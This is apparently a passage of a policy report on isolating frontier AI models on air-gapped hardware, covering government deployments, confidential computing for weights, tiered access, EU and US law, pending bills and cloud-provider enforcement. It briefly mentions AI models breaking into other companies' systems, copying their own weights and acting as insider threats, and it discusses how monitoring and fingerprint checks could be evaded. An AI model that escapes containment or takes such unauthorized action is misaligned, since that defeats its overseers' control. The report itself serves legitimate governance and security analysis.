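A year later, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff installed the model on Venado, which has about 3,480 Nvidia chips and which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) ranked as the world's 19th fastest supercomputer. Scientists at three nuclear laboratories use the model from their desktop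 computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The head of the computing center told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start.

Venado had served many kinds of research, and moving it to a classified network also cut off a number of unclassified projects. Largely for this reason, the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. An AI company that isolated its research might likewise have to buy duplicates of some of its computers.

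The Pentagon operates on a larger scale. Its agreements with the eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, cover networks for secret and top-secret data. Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a Palantir system for military operations. After a dispute with Anthropic early in 2026, the Pentagon began to replace Claude. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, including newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. That figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who has good reason to present the change as a success. Still, it suggests that a large organization can replace the models on its classified networks within months.

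The Pentagon has not described how new models reach those networks. At Los Alamos, people carried the weights in. Customers can also update a model on site. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system in which government agencies run Nvidia's open-weight models on isolated machines, retrain them there on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

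These systems are good evidence about running a finished model for users on a closed network, but much weaker evidence about training one there, which a frontier developer would need to do.

### Why governments isolated them

Governments put these models on closed networks mainly to protect the information users type in. Microsoft's William Chappell told Bloomberg that "you don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking" and later reveal something about them (Quartz, 2024). *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, makes a similar case for air-gapped AI. It cites the leak of Samsung's secret source code through ChatGPT and notes that a cloud provider can see everything its customers ask.

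None of this depends on how capable the model is. OpenAI sold o3 to the public over the internet while armed guards were delivering it to Los Alamos, so a thief could have tried to steal the weights from a connected copy. Isolation can prevent theft only if the developer removes every copy from connected servers, including the servers that paying customers use.

An isolated government copy may even have weaker protections against misuse than the public one. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A military has legitimate reasons to ask about weapons, which a public chatbot might refuse to discuss. But on a closed network the developer usually can't see the requests, so it relies heavily on the contract.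 In a dispute over such terms, Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes".

### How weights can stay encrypted in the cloud

A developer that leaves its model connected can still hide the weights from the company that owns the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design based on confidential computing. In simplified form, it works like this:

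1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key management system holds the key.
2. A cloud server starts a small program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware closes off even from the server's own operating system.
3. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs a document that contains it. This is the attestation. The document also contains a public key that the program has created for this one exchange.
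4. The key management system checks the signature and the fingerprint. If they match the approved program, it uses the public key to encrypt the key to the weights and sends it over. Only the program in the protected environment can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment, runs the model and sends out the answer.

The weights have to be unencrypted during computation, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. Some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt the weights internally. With others, the weights may travel unencrypted from the server's main processor to the chip, and an attacker with access to that connection might learn something about them.

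The key is the most obvious thing to steal. If it is stored in the cloud provider's key management system, a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the rules on who can use it and then decrypt the weights. The developer could keep the key on its own machines, but would then have to secure another network connection. It could also generate and keep the key inside the protected environment, which RAND's SL4 and SL5 in effect require. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key system offline until a server needs to load the weights.

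The design protects weights only while the model is in service, so it does not protect readable copies left over from training. The weights could also leak through a flaw in the program that decrypts them, or through a build tool that secretly alters that program. The developer and the cloud provider can guard against this tampering by each building the program from the same source code and comparing the results.

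Large developers have a further difficulty because they use several kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with different security features, and that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data center that holds them.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, cites RAND's support for confidential computing to back its design. But the company's chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, so that support is not independent. RAND also recommends keeping SL5 models on an isolated network, not just using confidential computing.

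Confidential computing does nothing to stop a customer who asks for help with a crime, and it can make such a customer harder to catch, because it can encrypt customers' questions so that neither the developer nor the cloud provider can read them. This protects privacy, but the developer would then have to run its misuse filters inside the protected environment and decide what those filters may report to its staff.

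### Who may use the model, and how much of it

Providers can limit misuse more easily by choosing who may use a model, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber abilities. Vetting keeps out strangers, but it is much less effective against an approved employee who turns to crime.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes extending this idea to all AI systems. Anyone, even anonymous users, could use the lowest-tier models and download their weights. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models under conditions, such as registration and monitoring, that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organizations with a legitimate need could use frontier models, and the operator would keep full records of that use.

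A model's capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record would each point to a tier, and the highest of these would apply. A model with fairly ordinary capability could therefore fall in the top tier if it ran for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. This is sensible, because a test of capability alone might clear such a model.

Toh and Jain want operators to be able to monitor, slow down, correct or cut off a model after release, but they do not require frontier models to be air-gapped. An operator can do this only while it controls the service.

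The table compares these measures with an air gap. The ratings are rough, since much depends on how well a developer carries out each measure.

| Measure | Theft of the weights | Misuse by customers | Unauthorized action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Strong against theft over the internet | Helps only by keeping most people out | Strong for outside systems, weak inside the facility |
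| Confidential computing | Strong against the cloud provider's staff and intruders on its servers; weaker against physical attacks and stolen keys | None | Makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights, but doesn't limit the tools it uses |
| Vetted users | Little | Strong against strangers, weak against approved users | Little |
| Tiered access | Little | Keeps the most dangerous abilities from most people | Some, if lower tiers exclude highly autonomous models |
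| Filters and monitoring | Little, though they may catch attempts at distillation | Partial | Partial, if the monitor stops the action in time |

A guarded cloud service protects against misuse better than an air gap does, and it keeps most of the product's value. It is weak against theft by a capable state, because the weights remain on machines that an intruder can reach over a network. It protects against unauthorized action by the model less well than against misuse, but better than against theft. A developer can deny a connected model the tools to act on other systems, but many customers are paying for those tools.

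This favors treating a company's models differently depending on what makes them valuable. If a model is useful mainly for automating AI research, theft is the greatest danger and the company loses relatively little by isolating it. The company loses a great deal by isolating a model it sells widely, and stopping misuse of that model requires controlling accounts wherever it runs.

### Who would be left outside

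Isolation would leave the strongest models with the companies and agencies that own secure facilities or have permission to enter them. Hospitals and small companies, which may face attacks from criminals with similar tools, would have to wait. Similar gaps in access can arise without an isolation rule. In May 2026, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model before the public could.

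Outside researchers would also lose access, and they already have little time with new models. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. If they also had to pass a background check and work in a guarded building, fewer of them could check a developer's claims. This would weaken an isolation rule, which depends on independent testers to judge which models are dangerous and which can safely return to the cloud.

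Supporters of isolation can reply that outsiders could work inside the facility. Venado is a partial precedent, because three laboratories share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* also provides for OpenAI researchers with security clearances to advise on safety there. Toh and Jain's two upper tiers would both require access for auditors and for testers who attack a model to find its flaws.

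Such visits could meet testers' needs fairly well. For example, a hypothetical facility with 20 visitors' desks could host about 520 two-week projects a year. That might be enough for the specialists who test frontier models, but it is tiny compared with the 1.3 million people who used GenAI.mil in its first five months.

The number of visitors matters less for some kinds of defense. If a browser maker's engineers spend two weeks inside and find a serious flaw, the company can send the repair to everyone who uses the browser. But if a hospital has configured its network badly, somebody has to examine that particular network, because the mistake exists only there. Staged access would therefore make sense. Makers of widely used software could go first, inside the facility if necessary, and hospitals could follow through a guarded cloud service once the makers had repaired the worst flaws.

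The harder part of the objection is who controls access to the model. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. In that case a customer shut out a supplier, but a company or agency with the only copy of a model could just as easily turn away a researcher who had embarrassed it. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the conditions of access. Those bodies would need a right to send testers into a facility over its owner's objections, which a voluntary arrangement cannot give them.

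## Does any law tie where a model may run to what it can do?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to move a model to isolated hardware because of what the model can do. Several laws require developers of the largest models to protect the weights, or at least to publish how they do so, but developers still choose where their models run. The nearest precedent is a January 2025 US export rule that restricted where a model's weights could be held based on how much computation was used to train it. The government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. Congress is now considering bills that would let officials block a dangerous model, and that power might extend to isolating one.

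### The EU's duty to secure the model and the building

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

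Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They must also provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unusually, this duty covers the machines and buildings that hold the weights as well as the weights themselves. But the Act doesn't define "adequate" or rule out a rented server with an internet connection.

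The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, is more specific. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version has each developer name the attackers it intends to keep out, including at least outsiders without state backing and the company's own insiders. In practice, that is close to SL3, two levels below SL5, where RAND calls for an isolated network.

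The code does recommend that a developer keep a register of every device and place where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, restrict entry to its data centers, and use confidential computing where appropriate. The developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. An isolation rule would need something like this register, since a developer can't move every copy of a model off connected servers without knowing where the copies are.

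The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and a model used only for a company's internal work can fall outside them. A developer that sold a weaker model and kept its best one for automating research might have very few duties under the Act for the best one, even though that is the model a foreign state would most like to steal and the one it would make the most sense to isolate.

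### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They must also report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law therefore regulates internal deployment only by requiring developers to disclose information about it.

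New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now similar to California's law. The legislature originally passed a stricter version that barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban. The ban would have limited deployment by restricting which models a developer could release, but it didn't address what hardware they ran on.

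Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Trigger | Security duty | Maximum penalty | Does it reach where a model runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly: the site must be secure, but may be connected |
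| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |

These state laws could still make isolation binding on a company that promised it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer's framework said that models past a certain threshold would run only on an isolated network, and the developer then ran one on ordinary servers, California's attorney general could sue. The developer could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change. None of the four company policies compared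 earlier contains such a promise.

The fines would also be too small to give companies much financial reason to build secure facilities. Nevo estimated that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, while the penalties would be a few million.

### The export rule that came closest

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which is best known for limiting how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published them.

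Under the rule, a company first had to count the operations used to train its model. If the total was below the threshold, the company could hold the weights wherever other rules allowed. Above the threshold, it needed a license to send the weights abroad, unless it qualified for an exception. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries had the broadest exception. They could hold the weights in much of the rest of the world if the site met security requirements, but not in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

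An isolation rule would have the same three parts as the Diffusion rule: a measure of the model, a list of permitted places and a security standard for each place. The Diffusion rule shows that American officials were once prepared to make all three binding.

The rule falls short as a precedent in other ways. It applied to models based on compute alone, without testing what they could do. It also mostly restricted location by country. A developer could keep the most capable model in the world on an ordinary connected server in Virginia without coming under the rule, because the weights had not left the United States. The rule restricted only the weights, not the model's outputs, so it did not require developers to stop serving customers through the cloud.

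Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. Those objections mainly concern the limits on chips and have little bearing on whether it was sensible to control weights. Because the rule never took full effect, nobody learned whether its security requirements would have worked. Later American rules on renting chips to foreign customers restrict who may use computing power, not where a model's weights may be stored.

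### Voluntary tests and a draft guideline

Federal policy now relies mostly on cooperation. At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House followed it in August with a voluntary framework for testing models.

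"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A company that sells to the government, or fears it, may well treat such a request as an order. But this informal pressure has so far concerned testing, release and audits rather than where models run. An auditor can check whether a company's security works as described without having any say over whether the servers should be online.

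NIST's draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, is the official document that deals most directly with the hardware. It came out of the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson mention physical air-gapping once. They list it with encryption and access management among the measures data centers need to keep training data "untainted and legally compliant", and they say it is only sometimes necessary.

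The passage is about laws that protect sensitive data, such as patients' medical records and certain government information. Under its reasoning, the need for an air gap depends on the data used to train a model rather than on what the model can do. A hospital group that trained a small, harmless model on patient files might need one, while a developer with a model capable of serious cyberattacks might not, if its training data was public.

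The draft contains ideas that an isolation standard could use. It treats AI agents as possible insider threats and suggests that some high-security data centers could limit how fast data enters and leaves. But it covers only the computing environment. NIST has left the building, the staff, the supply chain, and the power and cooling systems to related work, and an air gap depends heavily on the building and the staff.

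### Why a guideline is not a duty

Guo and Tomlinson write that data centers "must" put these layers of security in place, but the draft is technical advice and doesn't create an obligation as a statute would. Private organizations can choose whether to follow it, and NIST cannot fine a company that ignores it. The advice would become a duty only if a law or contract required companies to follow it and set some consequence for those that didn't.

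Guidelines can become requirements, usually through government purchasing. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), gives the example of NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that began as guidance for agencies. Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, now require contractors to apply it. The firm thinks SP 800-239 could become a requirement in the same way once NIST finishes it. Wiley Rein earns fees by helping companies comment on such drafts, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but its example is sound.

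An agency could use this route to require isolation fairly quickly. The Pentagon, for example, could refuse to buy from any developer that kept models above a stated capability on connected servers. But that would bind only companies that wanted the contract, and a government purchaser normally sets conditions only for the systems that serve it. A clause that isolated the Pentagon's copy of a model would leave the commercial copy online, as happened with o3 at Los Alamos.

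A guideline can also matter in court. If a stolen or uncontrolled model injured someone, a judge might ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and an official NIST publication would be useful evidence of what careful operators do. This gives companies some reason to follow it before a regulator requires them to. But a developer can currently follow all of SP 800-239 and still keep its most capable model on the internet.

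### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, three bills would give the federal government firmer control over frontier models, but none has become law. Hashim and colleagues describe a similar structure in all three, in which a new Commerce Department regulator would oversee the evaluation of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. All three would let states keep stronger laws.

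Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. She and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text is still useful to study because it comes close to an isolation rule without containing one.

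The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) starts from the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations. It would require large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and how they secure nonpublic weights against unauthorized transfer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for each of these subjects. The Under Secretary could perhaps use that power to set a security level for weights, which might include an isolated network.

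The bill presents two obstacles to requiring isolation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a company ordered to spend billions on a sealed facility would certainly argue that a rule about the contents of a framework could not require one. The bill also defines risk as acceptable only if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Isolation removes most of the benefits of a model sold to the public, so a developer could use this test to argue for staying in the cloud.

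The threshold is another weakness, because the July text would let the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it. As algorithms improve and dangerous models fall below it, only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

The July bill also allowed the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's models, including their use inside the company, according to the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. An order to take a model offline is arguably a restriction. But Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, so the blocking power is now a better legal basis for requiring isolation than the rules on frameworks.

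Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the checking, as they would under FRONTIER. Regulators in other industries often attach conditions to a license, and a license to release a model could in principle specify how securely the developer must hold the weights. But approval comes at release, and by then the weights may already have spent months on connected servers.

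Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Violations would carry civil penalties, and this emergency power to block a release is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

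The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as broad enough to ban fully automated AI research. An office that could ban that research could presumably also require it to take place on an isolated network, though a court might expect Congress to have said so explicitly.

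| Bill | Who would check the models | Power to stop a model | Most likely opening for an isolation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models; the July version allowed emergency orders that covered internal use | An order that restricts a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without approval | A condition attached to approval |
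| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halts | Government safety standards that apply before internal use |

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers powers to test, license, block and halt models, but mentions no specific power to order a model onto isolated hardware. This omission is understandable because lawmakers have been responding to models that broke into other companies' systems, and it is simpler to write a law that stops such a model than one that decides what kind of facility it must run in.

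SAFE would allow emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the standards would apply from about July 2028, well after Anthropic thinks its models might automate research. The delay would matter less for isolation, because the SL5 Task Force doesn't expect companies to be able to build a full facility before 2028 or 2029 anyway. A law could require companies to start construction in the meantime.

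Other proposals similarly concern whether a model is safe enough to use, and would leave the choice of hardware to the developer unless a regulator decided otherwise. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. California published recommendations in November for safety standards set by the state.

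### What an isolation rule could be built on

Among laws already in force, the EU's cybersecurity duty could most easily support an isolation rule. It is binding, covers physical infrastructure, and carries large fines. The Commission could argue without a new statute that no connected facility is "adequate" for a model with a certain ability. But its own code accepts much less, so a company that had followed the code would have a good defense. The Commission would first have to revise the code to name a higher security level for more capable models. Even then, the gap for purely internal models would remain.

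Export control would be the quickest way for the United States to tie where a model may run to what it can do. The Commerce Department wrote the Diffusion rule under powers it still has, and could issue a narrower rule for model weights without waiting for Congress. That could help stop a developer from putting its best model in a poorly guarded data center overseas, but it wouldn't affect the many models that never leave the country.

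Emergency powers are a poor alternative because they suit immediate dangers, such as a model that is attacking a network. A model on a rented server that would be disastrous if a foreign state copied it is a lasting danger, and may never become an immediate one. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes the California and federal proposals for assuming that somebody will recognize an imminent catastrophe in time. With theft, the first clear sign may come only after the weights have been taken.

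The SAFE AI Act's standards therefore look like the best proposed basis for a general rule. They would be permanent, they would apply before a company's own staff began to use a model, and government evaluators would already be on site to check. Congress would still have to add the rule in words, because a power to set safety standards does not plainly include a power to decide where a private company keeps its property. Something like this might do:

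> A developer shall store and run every copy of a covered model only on systems with no connection to a public network, and shall limit the rate at which data can leave those systems to a level set by the Secretary, until the Secretary determines that the model no longer requires such protection.

"Covered model" would be the hardest term to define. A bill from Senator Mark Warner offers one starting point. It defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by a count of operations, and covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Including models that could be modified is valuable because a thief could fine-tune stolen weights. But it also makes the definition very broad, since a determined expert could modify a great many models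 to do something dangerous. A workable law would keep the definition general and have the regulator publish the tests and the scores at which a model is covered.

The words "every copy" matter because a thief needs only one connected copy. That wording would also require a developer to withdraw a model that customers already use. For a product like Astra, lawmakers could give customers several months' notice, or exempt models already on sale and accept that their weights remain exposed.

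The clause deliberately leaves out the term "air gap". A strict reading of the term would ban the best designs available, RAND's sealed facility and the SL5 standard, because both include automatic links to the machines holding the weights. If the term were left undefined, the clause would allow the "logical" air gaps that some vendors sell.

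## Who could enforce such a rule, and how would they detect a breach?

A regulator could check fairly easily that a developer had put a model in an isolated facility, but it would be much harder to check that no copy remained elsewhere. The developer knows most about its copies but would be reporting on itself. A cloud provider can cut off a customer but usually can't tell which model that customer is running. Inspectors could check what both companies report, but Congress has not yet authorized any agency to send them for this purpose.

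### One model from test to inspection

Suppose Congress passes a rule like the clause proposed above. A developer sells a trillion-parameter model through two cloud providers, one of which owns part of the developer. An upgrade makes the model better at cyberattacks, so the developer has to retest it.

The developer tests the model, an independent tester repeats some of the tests, and the regulator compares the scores with its threshold. If a model is mistakenly scored above the threshold, a retest can correct the error. A score mistakenly below the threshold would be harder to correct, because once the model had been cleared, nobody later in the process would have a reason to look for the error.

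The regulator then orders the developer to take the model off connected servers. The order has to cover fine-tuned and compressed versions too, or the developer could change a few numbers in the weights and call the result a new model. The developer may appeal. If the appeal suspends the order, the weights stay exposed until the case ends. If it doesn't, customers may lose a service because of a faulty test. A sensible order would therefore ban new copies and require tighter security immediately, but let the service run for perhaps 90 more days to allow time for a quick appeal.

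Next, the developer has to find and erase its copies of the model. Suppose it has 1,500 loaded on servers, 60 saved during training, and 20 with researchers and outside testers, for a total of 1,580. If staff had a 99.9 percent chance of finding and erasing each copy, independent of the others, they would have only about a 21 percent chance of erasing them all.

Encryption makes it much easier to disable leftover copies of a model. The developer can encrypt the copy bound for the facility with a new key and then destroy the old keys, which makes every other encrypted copy useless, including those in forgotten backups. This fails if someone has saved an unencrypted copy or copied a key. The cloud providers can confirm that the developer has given up the servers on its list, but not that the list was complete.

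Most customers could switch to a weaker model during the 90 days. Those who had paid to fine-tune their own versions would lose that work, and those who ran the model on their own premises would have to erase it themselves and somehow prove that they had. Some customers would also ask the regulator for exemptions. A hospital that used the model to defend its network might have a good case, but even one exemption would leave a copy on a connected server.

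Finally, inspectors visit the facility. They can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights there with one taken during the test, to confirm that the model is the same. They can also trace cables and check who has entered. But inspecting the building would not reveal a second copy in another data center. If the inspectors wrongly approve the facility, the harm could grow, because the developer would bring its next dangerous models there too.

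### The developer's word

Only the developer can list every place where it has put a model, and even an honest list may be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI were both wrong in 2026 about whether their models could reach the internet, and neither seems to have meant to mislead. A developer that had to isolate a profitable model would also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly for stray copies.

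A regulator could make the list more reliable by having a named executive sign it, with a personal penalty for a false statement. Employees are another check, because a hidden copy is of little use to a company unless engineers maintain it and researchers work with it, and any of them could report it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to get AI companies to meet security standards, includes whistleblower protection in the strictest approach it describes.

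The regulator could also buy access to the developer's public service, like any customer, and try tasks that only the isolated model had been able to solve. This would be cheap and would not require legal authority to enter a building. It could catch a developer that continued to sell the model under another name, but not one that kept a hidden copy for its own research.

### What a cloud provider can see

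*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for enlisting companies that supply computing. Frontier models need huge data centers that only a few companies run, so a government could oversee many AI developers through those companies. Governments already use other businesses this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and banks must watch for suspicious payments.

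The article proposes that providers secure the infrastructure, keep records of who uses it, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal is meant to complement rules for developers. It also covers companies that run AI in their own data centers, so that developers could not escape oversight by hosting their own models.

A provider would start verification with its billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. It can estimate how much computation the customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the rental time and a typical rate of use. Power use and traffic between machines tend to differ between training a model and running one, so the provider can then compare both with what the customer has declared. Interviews with six providers suggested that they often collect such data already, to improve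 their services.

There is promising but limited evidence that providers could classify customers' work accurately. Programs trained on a public dataset of how AI chips behaved during more than 3,000 jobs have distinguished ten types of model design with 95 percent accuracy. As Heim and colleagues point out, researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a real data center would have, and even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Identifying a model's design also may not show whether an isolation rule applies to it, since a dangerous model and a harmless one may have the same design.

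The bigger limitation is that a provider would be good at noticing a developer training a new frontier model, or still serving the old one to millions of people, but bad at noticing a leftover copy. Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and few customers could rent that many without the provider noticing. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model in the example, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit on 16 of them. Someone running a single forbidden copy would look much like any other small customer, and a copy in storage would use no AI chips at all.

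Heim and colleagues consider it "highly feasible" to cut off an account, but they found that a provider could not cut off a single model without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers generally do that only with permission, to keep their systems working, or when the law requires it. In the example, the developer sells several models from the same account, so a provider acting alone could stop the dangerous one only by stopping them all, including those that customers are supposed to switch to.

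Confidential computing would hide the customer's program more thoroughly, but it could also let the customer prove facts about it. Heim and colleagues hope developers will eventually be able to prove, for example, that they ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. Under an isolation rule, a program in the protected environment could compare the fingerprint of any weights it loaded with a list of forbidden models. But changing just one of a trillion numbers gives the weights a new fingerprint, which would evade the list. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but every customer with a fine-tuned model would need approval to run it.

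In the example, one provider also owns part of the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that companies with such ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from rapid progress. They noted that Google builds data centers for its own AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. Their remedies include outside scrutiny, licenses for providers, spot checks, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. A developer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them saw all of it, much as criminals break up large payments to avoid a bank's reporting limit. To detect this, the providers would have to share information about customers they often have in common with competitors.

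Since 2024, President Trump has revoked the Biden administration's executive order that the article proposed building on, which told operators of very large computing clusters to report them. Some of the clues are also out of date. According to the article, a frontier training run would exchange little data with the internet, but some developers later gave models live web access during training, and OpenAI stopped doing so only in the autumn of 2026. Heim and colleagues had warned that such patterns would change and that providers would need to keep updating their methods.

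The article also focused mainly on training, where a count of operations is most informative. An isolation rule mostly concerns what happens after training, when a finished model can be stored on a disk or run on a few machines. The argument for using providers is still good, but for this rule they are better suited to confirming that a large service has closed than to finding copies of a model.

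### What American rules make providers check

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, said the proposal would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services and allow restrictions on customers who used those services for malicious cyber activity.

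Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that, besides collecting names and addresses, a provider would have to report any dealing with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The reporting duty applied only if the provider had "knowledge" of that possibility, but knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs.

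In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition asked that providers be able to rely on their customers' own certifications about AI models. Providers would not have had to examine customers' work, but the check would have consisted only of a signed statement from the customer being checked.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. The rule relied on two executive orders, the revoked one and one that Trump signed at the end of his first term.

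The US government has since made more progress by attaching conditions to chip exports. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration applied many of the abandoned Diffusion rule's customer checks case by case, even while it declined to enforce the rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for licenses to export certain chips. The buyer has to screen customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, and the applicant has to list remote users connected with China, Russia and several other countries. A third-party laboratory also has to confirm the chips' technical capabilities before each shipment leaves the United States, which is a useful precedent for having independent experts inspect hardware.

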